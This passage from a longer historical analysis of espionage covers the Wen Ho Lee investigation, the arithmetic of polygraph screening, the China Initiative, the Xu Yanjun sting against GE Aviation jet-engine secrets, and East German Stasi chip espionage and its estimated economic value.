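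A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox took the more alarming view. Its report, released in declassified form in May 1999, said China had stolen information on seven warheads and now had design information "on a par with our own", according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. The committee approved the report unanimously, but the committee had begun as an inquiry into satellite exports, and its staff heard about the W-88 only in mid-October 1998. The Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* points out that the committee took testimony on the W-88 loss at two hearings, so its evidence on the loss was much thinner than its evidence on satellites.

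Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), in *The Cox Committee Report*, found nothing in the public version of the Cox report that traced a Chinese weapon to an American design. They thought China was very unlikely to build a new generation of warheads from stolen data without nuclear tests. They acknowledged that the classified version might contain better evidence. Some of them had ties to the weapons laboratories, whose security the Cox report had condemned.

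It is well established that China stole US nuclear weapons information, but how much it stole is unclear. In their April 1999 damage assessment, the intelligence agencies concluded that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's weapons program (Congressional Research Service, 2000). They also listed legal sources, such as conferences, publications and declassified documents (Carnegie Endowment, 1999). They could not tell how much each source had contributed or whether China had any blueprints. In 2006 the Energy Department would say only that China had some W88 data, "and perhaps the complete W88 design" (Federation of American Scientists, *Declassification Declassified*, 2012).

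### How the search narrowed to one man

The FBI let the Energy Department conduct the first inquiry. Randy Bellows, a prosecutor who later reviewed the case for the Justice Department, called that inquiry "woefully inadequate" in the chapter *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*. One investigator, with part-time help from an FBI agent, spent eight months on it. They reviewed records at Los Alamos and at Livermore, the other laboratory that designs warheads, and interviewed three people, but they skipped Sandia, which turned the W-88 design into a usable weapon. They ruled out everyone at Livermore because a scientist there had misunderstood a question.

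The department's experts had established only a limited loss of data, but the final report to the FBI misdescribed their findings. Editors also cut the FBI agent's list of places still to check and removed another suspect without new evidence. That left Lee and his wife, Sylvia, who had also worked at Los Alamos, as the "most logical suspects". The FBI accepted this and investigated almost nobody else for nearly three years. An FBI supervisor who read the report later called it "a piece of junk" and thought there could easily be three hundred suspects.

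There were good reasons to investigate Lee, a Taiwanese-born American citizen who worked on the computer codes used to design nuclear weapons. In 1982 an FBI wiretap had caught him offering to find out who had informed on a Livermore scientist suspected of passing secrets to China. Lee then denied making the call. In 1994 the FBI learned that he knew a senior Chinese nuclear scientist he had never reported meeting, and that he had allegedly helped Chinese scientists with codes. But none of this connected him to the W-88 data.

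Robert Vrooman, a former counterintelligence officer at Los Alamos, said investigators had singled Lee out because he was Chinese American. Bellows and the Senate subcommittee both rejected this claim. An early plan proposed starting with employees "of Chinese heritage", but Bellows found that nobody had carried it out. The investigators had instead listed people who had access to the W-88 and had travelled to China or hosted Chinese visitors.

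That is good evidence that they did not simply sort the staff by ancestry. Still, a search based on travel to China would pick out many Chinese Americans with family or professional reasons to go there. Ancestry was also a factor in the FBI's 1997 request to put Lee under surveillance, which cited China's practice of recruiting ethnic Chinese abroad.

### What Lee copied

While the FBI was looking for the source of the W-88 data, Lee was building a private library of weapons files. Between 1993 and 1997 he moved secret files from the classified part of the Los Alamos computer system to the unclassified part, which was accessible from the internet, and then copied them onto portable tapes. The files included codes for designing nuclear weapons and the data needed to run them. They totaled more than 800 megabytes, or over 400,000 pages, and would nearly fit on a single CD.

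The laboratory's monitoring system compared each user's activity with their usual pattern, and in 1993 it flagged Lee's file transfers. But it flagged an average of 180 users a week, and nobody followed up on Lee's alert. Many other scientists were moving files at the time because the laboratory was changing its computers.

The FBI had an even better chance in 1994, when it began investigating the claim that Lee had helped China with computer codes, but it never examined his computer. Agents asked for access in 1996, but FBI lawyers decided they needed a special court warrant because they did not know that Lee had signed a form in 1995 consenting to monitoring. In 1997 the Justice Department refused to take the warrant request to court, partly because the FBI hadn't shown that Lee was the source of the W-88 data, so the focus on that theft helped to hide his copying.

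The FBI had also asked the Energy Department to leave Lee's access unchanged so he would not become suspicious. In August 1997 the FBI's director, Louis Freeh, said this was no longer necessary. The department did nothing for more than a year, according to Bellows's review, and Lee could still enter a vault holding 50,000 classified documents. He made another tape of weapons secrets in 1997.

In December 1998 a contractor gave Lee a polygraph test and wrongly reported that he had passed, and the FBI nearly dropped the case. Lee later told investigators that the tapes had been in his office on the day of the test. Agents found evidence of the copying only after he agreed to an office search in March 1999, and by then the tapes were missing.

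### Fifty-nine charges and one plea

The Energy Department fired Lee that month, and the FBI arrested him on 10 December 1999. He faced 59 charges of mishandling nuclear secrets. None was for espionage, but 39 carried a possible life sentence. A senior Los Alamos official testified that the files could "change the global strategic balance" in the wrong hands, and prosecutors persuaded Judge James Parker to deny bail. Lee spent about nine months in jail, in solitary confinement except for a one-hour family visit each week.

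On 13 September 2000 Lee pleaded guilty to one charge, unlawfully keeping a tape of defence information. The agreed sentence was the 278 days he had already served. He swore that he had never let anyone else have the tapes and had destroyed them. Prosecutors told the court that the deal gave them the best chance of learning what had happened to the tapes, and that a trial would have revealed nuclear secrets. Judge Parker noted that the government was also about to have to give him a large volume of documents.

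Parker apologised to Lee for the "unfair manner" of his detention and said that he himself had been led astray by government officials, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2000). But he also called the offence serious, said 278 days in custody was "not unjust" and thought a jury might have convicted Lee. Attorney General Janet Reno and Freeh told the Senate that a trial would have ended in conviction on every charge (The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer).

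The Senate subcommittee blamed both Lee and the government. It accepted that Lee had endangered extremely sensitive secrets and had repeatedly lied. But it could not square the government's claim that he was too dangerous for bail with the government's nine-month wait to arrest him or its sudden decision to free him. The subcommittee suspected that the harsh conditions of his detention might have been meant to force a confession. It is still not known why Lee made the tapes.

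The FBI began a broader search for the source of the W-88 data only in September 1999, four years after the Energy Department had reported the loss. If that source was still working in the weapons program, the focus on Lee had protected them for years.

### The arithmetic of screening

By the end of 1999, Los Alamos had introduced a new polygraph procedure for its scientists. A polygraph records signs of stress, such as changes in heart rate, while someone answers questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) explains why even a fairly accurate test is bad at finding a few spies among thousands of loyal employees.

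Suppose 10 of 10,000 employees are spies. The test catches 80 percent of spies but also fails 16 percent of everyone else. It therefore catches 8 spies and wrongly flags 1,598 loyal people. The chance that someone who fails is a spy is:

spies who fail ÷ everyone who fails = 8 ÷ (8 + 1,598) = about 0.5 percent, or 1 in 200

Examiners can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger signs of stress before they fail someone, but then they miss more spies. The last two rows below are the National Research Council's figures. The first row is an estimate for a more sensitive setting, from a standard statistical model that closely reproduces the other two rows.

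| Setting | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal staff flagged | Spies among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sensitive | 9 | 1 | About 3,000 | About 1 in 330 |
| Sensitive | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | About 1 in 200 |
| Strict | 2 | 8 | 39 | About 1 in 20 |

The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of employees correctly, mostly because nearly all of them are loyal, but it misses eight of the ten spies. The National Research Council expected the real polygraph to do worse than this in screening. Almost all the research tested whether people were lying about a specific event, such as a staged theft, which is easier to judge than whether they are lying in answer to a general question about past contacts. Trained spies may also learn to control their reactions. Some evidence suggested that truthful members of stigmatised groups can react as if they were lying, which would add to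 the false alarms among people already under unfair suspicion.

Polygraphs can still deter spies or prompt confessions, as when Edward Lee Howard's tests led him to admit misconduct to the CIA. The National Research Council accepted these uses but advised against relying on the test to detect spies. It also warned that false alarms could cause laboratories to lose skilled staff. In October 2006 the Energy Department stopped using polygraphs to screen employees unless it had a specific reason (Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*).

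A warning is much stronger evidence when there is already independent evidence against someone. If 1 in 20 people under investigation were spies, a failed test with the same error rates would raise the chance to about 1 in 5. The Senate subcommittee suggested a similar approach to the Los Alamos computer alerts. Checking all 180 each week might have been too much work, but counterintelligence staff could have checked whether any involved people already under investigation. In 1994 that would have led them to Lee. This works only if the original suspicion rests on conduct, because investigating people for their ancestry or ordinary travel brings back the problem of mass screening.

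### The China Initiative

In November 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a campaign against the theft of trade secrets and other economic espionage. From 2019 it largely targeted academics, according to MIT Technology Review. Prosecutors charged many of them with hiding Chinese funding or jobs from the US agencies that paid for their research, not with stealing anything.

The Daily Northwestern (2025) reports that by December 2021 the department had prosecuted at least 150 people in 77 cases, about three-quarters of which had not produced a conviction. That share probably includes pending cases, so it is not a failure rate. The department had brought only 12 academic cases by September 2021 and won four convictions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021). That December a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a former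 head of Harvard's chemistry department, but the case against the MIT engineer Gang Chen soon collapsed (Chemistry World's *What next for the US’s China Initiative*).

The Justice Department defended the program by pointing to the scale of Chinese theft, saying that about 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions involved conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. FBI director Christopher Wray said Beijing used researchers and graduate students as "non-traditional collectors", and told Congress in 2021 that the bureau had about 2,000 open cases linked to the Chinese government. Chinese espionage was real, but these figures partly reflect where the FBI chose to look, and an open case may involve the wrong suspect, as Lee's did. When the department ended the program in February 2022, Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen said he had found no bias in the department's decisions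 but conceded that the program had created a harmful perception of bias.

By then many scientists were afraid. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), by Yu Xie and colleagues, surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities. It found that 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States, and 45 percent of those who had previously held federal grants now avoided applying for them. Those who thought about leaving may not have left, and frightened scientists may have been more likely to answer. But the paper also used addresses on scientific publications to show that a growing number of Chinese-origin scientists were moving from the United States to China. The pandemic and better-funded Chinese universities probably contributed, so the China Initiative's share is uncertain. Scientists who move take their tacit knowledge with them, so a program that drives them out can give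 China expertise without any espionage.

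## Chinese intelligence and jet engine makers

In October 2018, a month before it launched the China Initiative, the US Justice Department announced that it had in custody Xu Yanjun, an officer in the Jiangsu branch of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service. Xu had tried to get jet engine secrets from an employee of GE Aviation in Ohio. The FBI obtained years of backups from his phone, so the record covers the MSS's side of the operation as well as the target's.

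### Why China wanted the engines

A large fan at the front of an airliner's engine draws in air. Some of the air goes to the core, where burning fuel drives a turbine that turns the fan. The rest flows around the core and provides most of the thrust. The turbine blades work in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. The casing around the fan has to contain a fan blade that breaks off at full speed. GE makes fan blades and casings from carbon composites, which weigh less than metal.

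China struggled to build jet engines even with help from Rolls-Royce, which in 1976 sold it the rights and machinery to make the Spey, a military engine. *Powering Proliferation*, by Holderness, Velazquez and colleagues, says production should have started in about ten years but took more than thirty. It attributes the delay to a shortage of tacit knowledge, and notes that Chinese factories still had to import the most complex machine tools. Chinese engines lasted at most a quarter as long as Western ones.

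Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that military technology has become so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. If so, stealing engine data was a poor investment. Chinese intelligence evidently disagreed, or thought stolen details could at least solve particular problems.

The demand came partly from the C919, an airliner that the state-owned manufacturer COMAC was developing to compete with Boeing and Airbus. COMAC chose the LEAP-1C as the plane's only Western engine in December 2009, according to GE Aerospace (formerly GE Aviation), which makes the engine with the French company Safran through a joint venture, CFM. COMAC could buy as many engines as it needed, but only while Washington allowed the sales, a risk that a Chinese engine would remove. The Trump administration suspended LEAP-1C exports for a time during a trade dispute in 2025 (于,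 2026, *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步*).

### The invitation to Nanjing

Between 2013 and 2018, Xu and his colleagues invited foreign aviation specialists to give talks in China. The appeals opinion in *United States v. Yanjun Xu* (Davis, 2024) describes how this worked. Chinese engineers told Xu which technology they needed. A university or state company hosted the guest, and Xu paid for the guest's travel and, after the talk, a fee. The engineers met the guest, then judged what the information was worth and decided what to ask for next. Xu usually posed as Qu Hui, an official of a provincial science association.

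Soviet officers had met potential recruits at other people's conferences, but Xu arranged his own events, so he could choose the speaker and the audience. He mostly approached people with ties to China, for whom the trip was also a free visit home. In a recording that prosecutors played at his trial, he told Chinese engineers that experts abroad would find it very difficult to take large batches of material because their companies' security was tight. A talk gave him access to what the experts remembered and whatever they had brought on their laptops. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the MSS copied computers in guests' hotel rooms while the guests were at dinner.

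In March 2017 Chen Feng, an official of the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, contacted a GE Aviation engineer through LinkedIn. The engineer had grown up in a poor Chinese village and worked on composite fan casings. He told The New York Times that he felt honoured to be invited to give a talk (*The Daring Ruse That Exposed China’s Campaign to Steal American Secrets*, 2023). He warned Chen that he could not discuss GE's proprietary work, but he never asked GE for permission to give the talk because he was sure it would refuse.

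To save time preparing his slides, he put five export-controlled GE training files on his personal laptop. At the talk on 2 June, he declined to answer a student's question about the structure of a material in one of his pictures. Chen gave him $3,500 in cash.

His refusal to answer did not fully protect the files. WCPO's *How the Cincinnati FBI cracked the Chinese spy case at GE Aviation*, which draws on a sealed FBI affidavit, reports that when the projector gave trouble, he let a university employee plug a USB drive into the laptop, which held all five files. He also left his slides on the auditorium's computer and, after he got home, emailed a student to ask that they be deleted.

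### The FBI's trap

On 1 November 2017 GE collected the disks and laptops of everyone in the engineer's group, supposedly for a computer security review. GE's security officers then asked him about his trip, and he said he had seen only friends and family. He repeated this to two FBI agents, who had evidence that he had been to the university.

FBI agent Bradley Hull said in SpyCast's *Tricked and Extradited* (2026) that the interview lasted nearly eight hours. Hull told the engineer that the FBI would not recommend charges against him if he helped it go after the people who had targeted him. The engineer agreed, and prosecutors never charged him.

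The engineer wrote to Nanjing offering to give another talk around Chinese New Year. Hull had picked the date because the university would be empty, and Chen passed the engineer on to Xu as expected. By then the FBI had search warrants for Xu's online accounts, where he had backed up photographs of his identity card and pay slips, and a diary that recorded his affairs, his stock market losses and his quarrels with his boss. The FBI had the engineer complain about a difficult boss too. The engineer wrote the messages himself, following a script that branched depending on Xu's replies.

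In January 2018 Xu asked for documents on the design of fan casings, and GE supplied one that looked useful but contained nothing of value. Xu replied with a list of "domestic requirements". He then asked for a list of every file on the engineer's work laptop, and GE removed the sensitive entries before the engineer sent it. Xu thought the contents sounded like "pretty good stuff" and asked the engineer to bring the laptop to Europe. According to Hull, the MSS planned to take it in Amsterdam, keep it for a week and return it in Paris.

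The FBI wanted to arrest Xu in Belgium, which had agreed to help and whose economic espionage law was similar to the American one, which would make extradition easier. Xu's superiors had approved travel only to the Netherlands and France, and he swore at the engineer when the plan changed. The engineer's excuse was that his boss expected the GE team at an Easter lunch in Brussels. FBI staff from the embassy posed as the team at brunch in case the MSS was watching.

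On 1 April 2018 Belgian police arrested Xu and a colleague near the café where he expected to meet the engineer. Xu was carrying $7,000 in envelopes, blank memory cards and an empty hard drive.

### Conviction, sentence and release

Belgium extradited Xu that October. His lawyers argued that he was only arranging an academic exchange and that the FBI had tricked him. On 5 November 2021 a jury in Cincinnati convicted him on all four counts. Two were for conspiracy and two for attempt, so prosecutors did not have to prove he had obtained any of GE's secrets. The judge sentenced him to 20 years in November 2022, and the appeals court upheld both the conviction and the sentence in August 2024.

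Xu served about a third of his sentence. On 22 November 2024 President Joe Biden granted clemency to him and two other Chinese prisoners (Rumpf-Whitten and Heinrich, 2024, *US swaps prisoners with China, releasing 3 convicted spies*). In return China freed three Americans, Mark Swidan, Kai Li and John Leung, in an exchange that reportedly took months to arrange (BBC, *US and China swap three prisoners each in exchange*).

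At Xu's sentencing, estimates of what the theft would have cost varied widely. The probation office started from a GE estimate that one engine cost $107 million to develop. Xu's lawyers proposed zero, arguing that any lost advantage was speculative. The judge assumed that a Chinese rival would take 1 percent of GE's commercial engine business for one year, which came to about $50 million. Hull, however, says GE valued the data on that one laptop at $1.42 billion, counting salaries, testing and information, which is nearly thirty times the judge's figure. That valuation measures what GE had spent, which may be far more than GE would have lost or China would have gained, because a rival with the files would still have had to build a working engine.

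### Hackers with help inside

Three weeks after announcing Xu's extradition, the Justice Department published an indictment of two other Jiangsu intelligence officers, a group of hackers, and two employees of a French aerospace company, which The New York Times identifies as Safran. The department's *Chinese Intelligence Officers and Their Recruited Hackers and Insiders Conspired to Steal* summarises the charges, which no court has tested.

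The hackers allegedly first broke into a supplier, Capstone Turbine in Los Angeles, by 8 January 2010, weeks after COMAC picked the LEAP-1C. Over the next five years they allegedly broke into companies in Arizona, Massachusetts and Oregon that made parts for the engine. Adam Kozy, a security researcher who studied the attacks, noticed that the victims all made components for the C919. COMAC was buying from these suppliers while, if the charges are true, Chinese intelligence was stealing from them so that Chinese firms could replace them.

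Safran had an office in Suzhou, in Xu's province. Prosecutors accuse Tian Xi, an engineer there, of installing malware supplied by an MSS officer on a company computer in January 2014. Messages in Xu's account suggest the target was the laptop of a colleague visiting from France, and that the plan took many weeks to carry out. "The horse is planted," Tian wrote to Xu afterward. A month later, foreign law enforcement warned Safran about the malware. Gu Gen, the Suzhou office's head of IT and security, allegedly passed the warning on. The same day, the accused officers and hackers had an internet domain deleted that could link the malware to them.

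Xu's conviction does not settle what happened at Safran because, as Davis explains, the jurors had to agree that a conspiracy existed but not on any particular act within it. Still, messages from the officer's own account are better evidence than most indictments contain.

If the account is accurate, the recruits and the hackers each made up for what the other lacked. Tian had physical access to a computer that the hackers could not reach from outside, and Gu could tell them when to cover their tracks. Using malware also required less of a recruit, who might be willing to infect one laptop but not to copy thousands of files. Hackers can take a drawing without understanding why the designer chose that shape. Xu's plan for GE would have addressed this problem, because he expected to get both a laptop full of files and the engineer who used them. His photographs included a handwritten page of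 detailed questions about GE's fan blades.

### Why the defence worked at GE

The FBI confronted the engineer five months after his talk, whereas investigators took about five years to get a lead on Klaus Fuchs's spying in the United States. How the FBI found out so quickly is not public. SpyCast reports that US officials found the engineer carrying thousands of dollars in cash on his way home, but the FBI will not say how Xu came to its attention. It is also not known whether GE had noticed the downloads. If the tip came from secret intelligence, other companies cannot count on getting one.

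GE could have responded to the warning by simply firing its employee. Hull says he has known many companies that, on hearing of a suspect employee, asked for the name, fired the person and considered the matter closed. This protects the remaining files, but the company never learns what was taken, and the intelligence officer can approach someone else. The Dutch laboratory FDO responded similarly when it moved A. Q. Khan off centrifuge work, and he took what he knew to Pakistan. Hull obviously wants companies to call the FBI, but Khan's case supports his argument. GE instead took part in a deception, and its experts approved every document that went to Xu. This was much easier than the CIA's effort to plant faulty chips in Soviet equipment, because the documents only had to look convincing for a few months.

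The engineer was useful because Xu already trusted him. If the FBI had arrested him, it might have won an export control case but lost its means of reaching Xu. The engineer was frightened and had already lied, and the offer gave him a reason to change sides.

But his punishment was harsh for a fairly small offence. GE put him on unpaid leave and later fired him, and his agreement with prosecutors barred him from ever working in aviation again. He drove for Uber Eats for a couple of weeks before he found another engineering job. Other employees who hear his story may well decide to keep quiet about a trip they regret. GE's rules had already given him a reason to hide his trip, since he said approval was difficult to get even for conferences in the United States. He might have mentioned the invitation if reporting it had not meant asking for permission he expected GE to refuse.

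Xu's carelessness also helped the FBI. He kept his diary, details of his real identity and his messages to sources in an account that a court ordered an American company to open. An officer who kept his records off his phone would have left the FBI much less evidence.

### What it missed

The engineer had taken the five training files to Nanjing and back before the FBI spoke to him, and it is unclear whether anyone copied them. GE called the impact "minimal", but it had a reason to play down the damage because it had customers and investors to reassure.

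Xu had also been at work since at least 2013. Arthur Gau, an engineer at Honeywell, accepted $5,000 and his airfare for a talk in Nanjing in 2017, and later pleaded guilty to exporting controlled information without a licence. An engineer at the aviation company Fokker agreed to visit after Xu helped the engineer's parents, who had lost their home to a redevelopment project. Xu's devices held more than 2,000 contacts, which Hull says included people at the vast majority of Western aviation companies. Many were probably not sources, and some worked in China's own industry. The FBI might have learned more from the phone Xu's colleague was carrying, but someone wiped it remotely around the time of the arrest.

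The hacking had ended by then. The February 2014 warning to Safran did not stop the intrusions elsewhere, and a parts maker in Oregon was still removing the group's malware in May 2015. Another leak at GE involved Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer who specialised in turbine seals at the company's power business in New York State until the summer of 2018. A court later sentenced him for conspiring to steal GE's turbine secrets to benefit China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

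Xu's preference for people with family in China may also tempt investigators to suspect everyone who fits that description, as investigators were accused of doing with Wen Ho Lee. By the time of the interview, the FBI had better grounds for suspecting the GE engineer, who had hidden his visit to the university and taken restricted files with him. It is not known whether the FBI had any grounds beyond a trip to China when it first took an interest in him.

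Almost 17 years after the first alleged intrusion, C919s in airline service still fly with a foreign engine, the LEAP-1C. Its intended Chinese replacement, the CJ-1000A, has been in development since 2016, according to Asia News Network's *Why China is racing to develop its own commercial jet engine*. It has passed most of its certification tests, and 于 reports that industry insiders expect approval in 2027 or 2028, with test flights on the C919 to follow. This slow progress fits the view of Holderness and colleagues that China had not managed to turn stolen data into engines. Nobody outside the program can say how much longer development would have taken without that data. But the CJ-1000A's designers want it to use 7 percent less fuel than the LEAP-1C, which they could not achieve just by copying that engine.

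## Chip technology: what was gained from stolen designs and from hired engineers

East Germany's gains from espionage are easier to study than those of China's engine makers because a catalogue of the technical intelligence East German agents collected in the West survives. Economists have used it to estimate what the spying was worth. The agents mainly targeted computers and chips. The chip industry also lets us compare stolen documents with experienced engineers, since engineers often move between rival chipmakers and some have taken files with them.

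### East Germany's one-megabit chip

A factory makes memory chips on discs of silicon, in hundreds of steps that print patterns with light, etch material away and add new layers. The design shows where each part of the circuit goes. The process, which includes the gases, temperatures and timing at every step, determines how many chips work. A factory with a poor process can still produce a few working chips for a demonstration, but each one is very expensive because most of the others are scrap.

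East Germany started chip research early but wasted its head start. *Werner Hartmann und der Aufbau der Mikroelektronikindustrie in der DDR* (Augustine 2003) describes how the physicist Werner Hartmann set up a chip research institute in 1961, the year the American firm Fairchild began selling the first integrated circuits. A senior physicist in the ruling party had suggested "observation research", but Hartmann insisted on an institute that would develop its own processes and equipment. The government gave him little help. At least thirteen senior officials were responsible for building up the institute at different times between 1961 and 1963, and the institute did not start developing integrated circuits until 1966.

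In 1977 the Central Committee of East Germany's ruling party learned that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics, according to Marotz's article for the DDR Museum in Berlin, *On the way to world class* (2014). The leadership declared the field a key technology and put billions of marks into it. Western export controls kept out much of what the factories needed, so the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, obtained embargoed hardware, software and know-how in the West, as the online archive Stasi-Mediathek explains.

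East German factories could request Western technology from their country's spies, much as Soviet design bureaus did. The Stasi had branch offices in some state-owned industrial groups and asked senior employees there which Western technologies and publications to look for, according to *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall* (2024). One of these groups was Carl Zeiss Jena, which made optical instruments and chip-making equipment.

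*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) recounts the history of one East German request for chip technology, which the historian Kristie Macrakis pieced together from Stasi files. On 27 November 1986 Wolfgang Biermann, the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, applied for "documents and samples of the 1-megabit chip". In May 1988 an agent codenamed Zelter delivered information on making highly integrated circuits, and a memory chip followed in June. On 3 September an agent codenamed Joker supplied the technology for the one-megabit chip. Nine days later Carl Zeiss Jena presented its own version, the U61000, to the East German leader, Erich Honecker. Joker's delivery came too late to shape that chip, although it might have helped with later production.

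The Stasi also obtained chip designs from Toshiba and Siemens. According to the German newspaper Jungle World, East German engineers soon realised that the designs were useless to them because they did not suit the country's existing technology and factories. The engineers had to develop their own. Carl Zeiss Jena and a Dresden company built the electron-beam writers, coating machines and other equipment that the embargo kept out. The Politburo approved the project in February 1986, and the engineers had working samples less than three years later. If Jungle World is right, the engineers contributed much more to the chip than the Stasi did.

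However, the chip failed as a product. The research centre in Dresden made only small quantities, and Marotz writes that each one would have cost 100 times as much as its Western counterpart. Toshiba had been mass-producing one-megabit chips for two years and was developing a four-megabit chip.

The Stasi's help also made work at Carl Zeiss Jena harder. Buthmann, a historian of the Stasi, writes that the agency set the company's security rules, which were strict partly because the company did military work and partly to hide the purchase of embargoed goods. Excessive secrecy then spread from military production to the rest of the company. Secrecy had caused similar trouble in the Soviet bomb project.

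### Estimating what the spying was worth

The Stasi's database of scientific and technical intelligence survived the fall of the Berlin Wall only by luck. It lists 189,725 pieces of information received between 1968 and 1989, with a date, source and keywords for each. Nearly 3,000 informants supplied them, but at least half delivered no more than four items each. The most productive informant, codenamed Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344. Most informants in Western companies were mid-ranking engineers and other salaried staff, not heads of research.

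Glitz and Meyersson used the keywords to match 151,627 items to 16 industries. About 100,000 of them concerned computers, electronics and office machines. They then looked at each industry's total factor productivity, which is how much it produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. It rises when companies adopt better technology, though better management can raise it too. West German industries were usually far more productive than East German ones, and the economists tested whether the gap narrowed in the three years after a large inflow of intelligence. In simplified form, their main equation is:

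change in the gap over the next three years = −0.049 × (items received in the past three years ÷ East German output in millions of euros) + other influences

The gap is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity, so a small change in it is roughly a percentage change in that ratio. The other influences include patent applications, the initial gap, and anything peculiar to an industry or a period. The inflow typically varied by 1.4 items per million euros of output (one standard deviation), so an increase of that size narrowed the gap by 0.049 × 1.4 = 0.069, or about 7 percent.

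This relationship could be misleading if the Stasi sent more spies into industries that the government was also investing more in. Glitz and Meyersson therefore looked at productive informants who had stopped reporting. Many had probably retired or lost their jobs for reasons unrelated to East German economic plans. Using only the changes in intelligence that these departures predicted, they found an effect more than twice as large. This estimate may be too high, because West German counterintelligence could have worked hardest in the industries that were advancing fastest.

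The economists also found that the information the Stasi stole could not explain productivity in 18 other developed countries, which did not receive it. This makes it less likely that their result simply reflects trends in West German industry. But 16 industries are a small sample, and the economists had to use patents as a stand-in for research spending because they had no consistent figures for it.

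In the 2017 version of their paper, Glitz and Meyersson estimated that the average productivity gap between East and West Germany would have been 6.3 percentage points larger in 1989 without espionage. The headline figure in the version published in the *American Economic Review* (2020) was that East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 percent lower without espionage. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses this as espionage keeping productivity about 15 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. On that measure the 2017 estimate was only about 6.5 percent, so the estimated benefit more than doubled. The estimated value also rose, from 4.6 billion euros for 1988 to roughly 10 billion euros a year. The published figures should take precedence, but such a large revision shows how much they depend on the method.

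Both versions attribute most of the benefit to a few good pieces of information. From 1980 the Stasi graded much of what it received, and it judged only 2.8 percent of the graded items "very valuable". In the 2017 version, each of these had roughly 70 times the effect of an average item. Oddly, items graded "valuable" had no clear effect, while some that the Stasi considered poor apparently helped. Soviet officials had also thought little of most of what their own collectors brought in, so it is plausible that most of what the Stasi collected made little difference.

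The benefit was also much larger in industries where East Germany was already close to the West. The estimated effect was about twelve times as large in the quarter of cases with the smallest initial gap as in the quarter with the widest, where it was too small to distinguish from zero. Glitz and Meyersson think engineers in the more advanced industries were better able to use what they received.

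### How the spying could pay while the chip failed

According to the 2017 estimates, East Germany's electronics industry gained a great deal from espionage but still fell further behind West Germany's. The table gives West German productivity as a multiple of East German productivity.

| | 1972 | 1989 | 1989 without espionage (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 industries | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Computers, electronics and office machines | 4.8 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

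Roughly 100,000 pieces of intelligence only slowed the decline because Western electronics was advancing so quickly. Carl Zeiss Jena had a similar problem, since Toshiba was working on the next generation of memory by the time the East German chip appeared.

Most of the 16 industries did not make chips, and excluding electronics reduced the estimated effect of each item only slightly. The American Economic Association cites synthetic textiles, where East German production of polyester fibre and polyester silk moved closely with the number of intelligence reports on them. A slightly outdated polyester process still makes usable cloth, but a memory chip loses much of its value once a rival sells a better one for less.

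Older electronics could be worth copying too. By 1970 East German experts had obtained and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360, and by 1973 the Dresden company Robotron was building 80 to 100 computers a year. A factory that had no computer would benefit from one several years behind IBM's best. The one-megabit chip was much harder because East Germany had to match a product that Western factories had only just learned to make cheaply.

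Macrakis judged the Stasi's technical espionage a failure because its secrecy conflicted with the openness that research needs, and because stealing technology drew resources away from developing it. Glitz and Meyersson consider the program a success, but they support part of her argument with their finding that East German industries applied for fewer patents after a large inflow of intelligence. For the typical increase of 1.4 items per million euros, the fall equaled about half the average number of applications. Companies may have gained from Western technology in the short run while losing some of their ability to invent. When Germany reunified in 1990, they lost the Stasi's deliveries and had to compete with Western companies with decades of research experience.

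The spying itself was cheap. The last head of the foreign intelligence service told a parliamentary committee that the service's annual operating budget in the late 1980s was 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. The Stasi's own estimate of the benefits was far higher, at more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year. But this comparison leaves out the billions the state spent on microelectronics, and the stolen documents would have been worth nothing without factories and engineers.

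### Engineers who changed employers

The Stasi's best sources in Western companies were useful only while they kept their jobs. In several recent cases, engineers moved to a competitor or a supplier. A competitor that hires an engineer gets someone who can explain the documents, adapt them to new equipment and solve problems the documents don't cover.

In 2015 Stephen Chen, who headed the Taiwanese subsidiary of the American memory maker Micron, moved to the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC. UMC then agreed to develop memory chips for Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese state-backed company. Chen recruited engineers from Micron, and according to the US Justice Department two of them brought confidential files. When UMC's computer staff found Micron material on one engineer's machine, UMC issued laptops that were not connected to its network, which let the team keep using the files undetected. UMC pleaded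 guilty to trade secret theft in October 2020 and was fined $60 million. In February 2024, after a trial, a federal judge in San Francisco acquitted Jinhua because prosecutors had not proved their case. But the US government had already hurt Jinhua more than a fine could have by cutting it off from American chip-making equipment in October 2018, and UMC had suspended the project.

South Korea's Samsung lost memory technology to CXMT, a Chinese company founded in 2016. A former Samsung manager named Kim joined CXMT that year, and in February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced him to seven years in prison for leaking Samsung's process for making memory chips. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten more people, including former Samsung employees, over a newer generation of the technology. They accuse one researcher of copying hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before leaving for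 CXMT. Adolf Tolkachev had used the same method in Moscow. If the charge is true, Samsung's controls on electronic files could not have stopped the copying, and one notebook held much of what CXMT needed to know about the order and settings of the steps.

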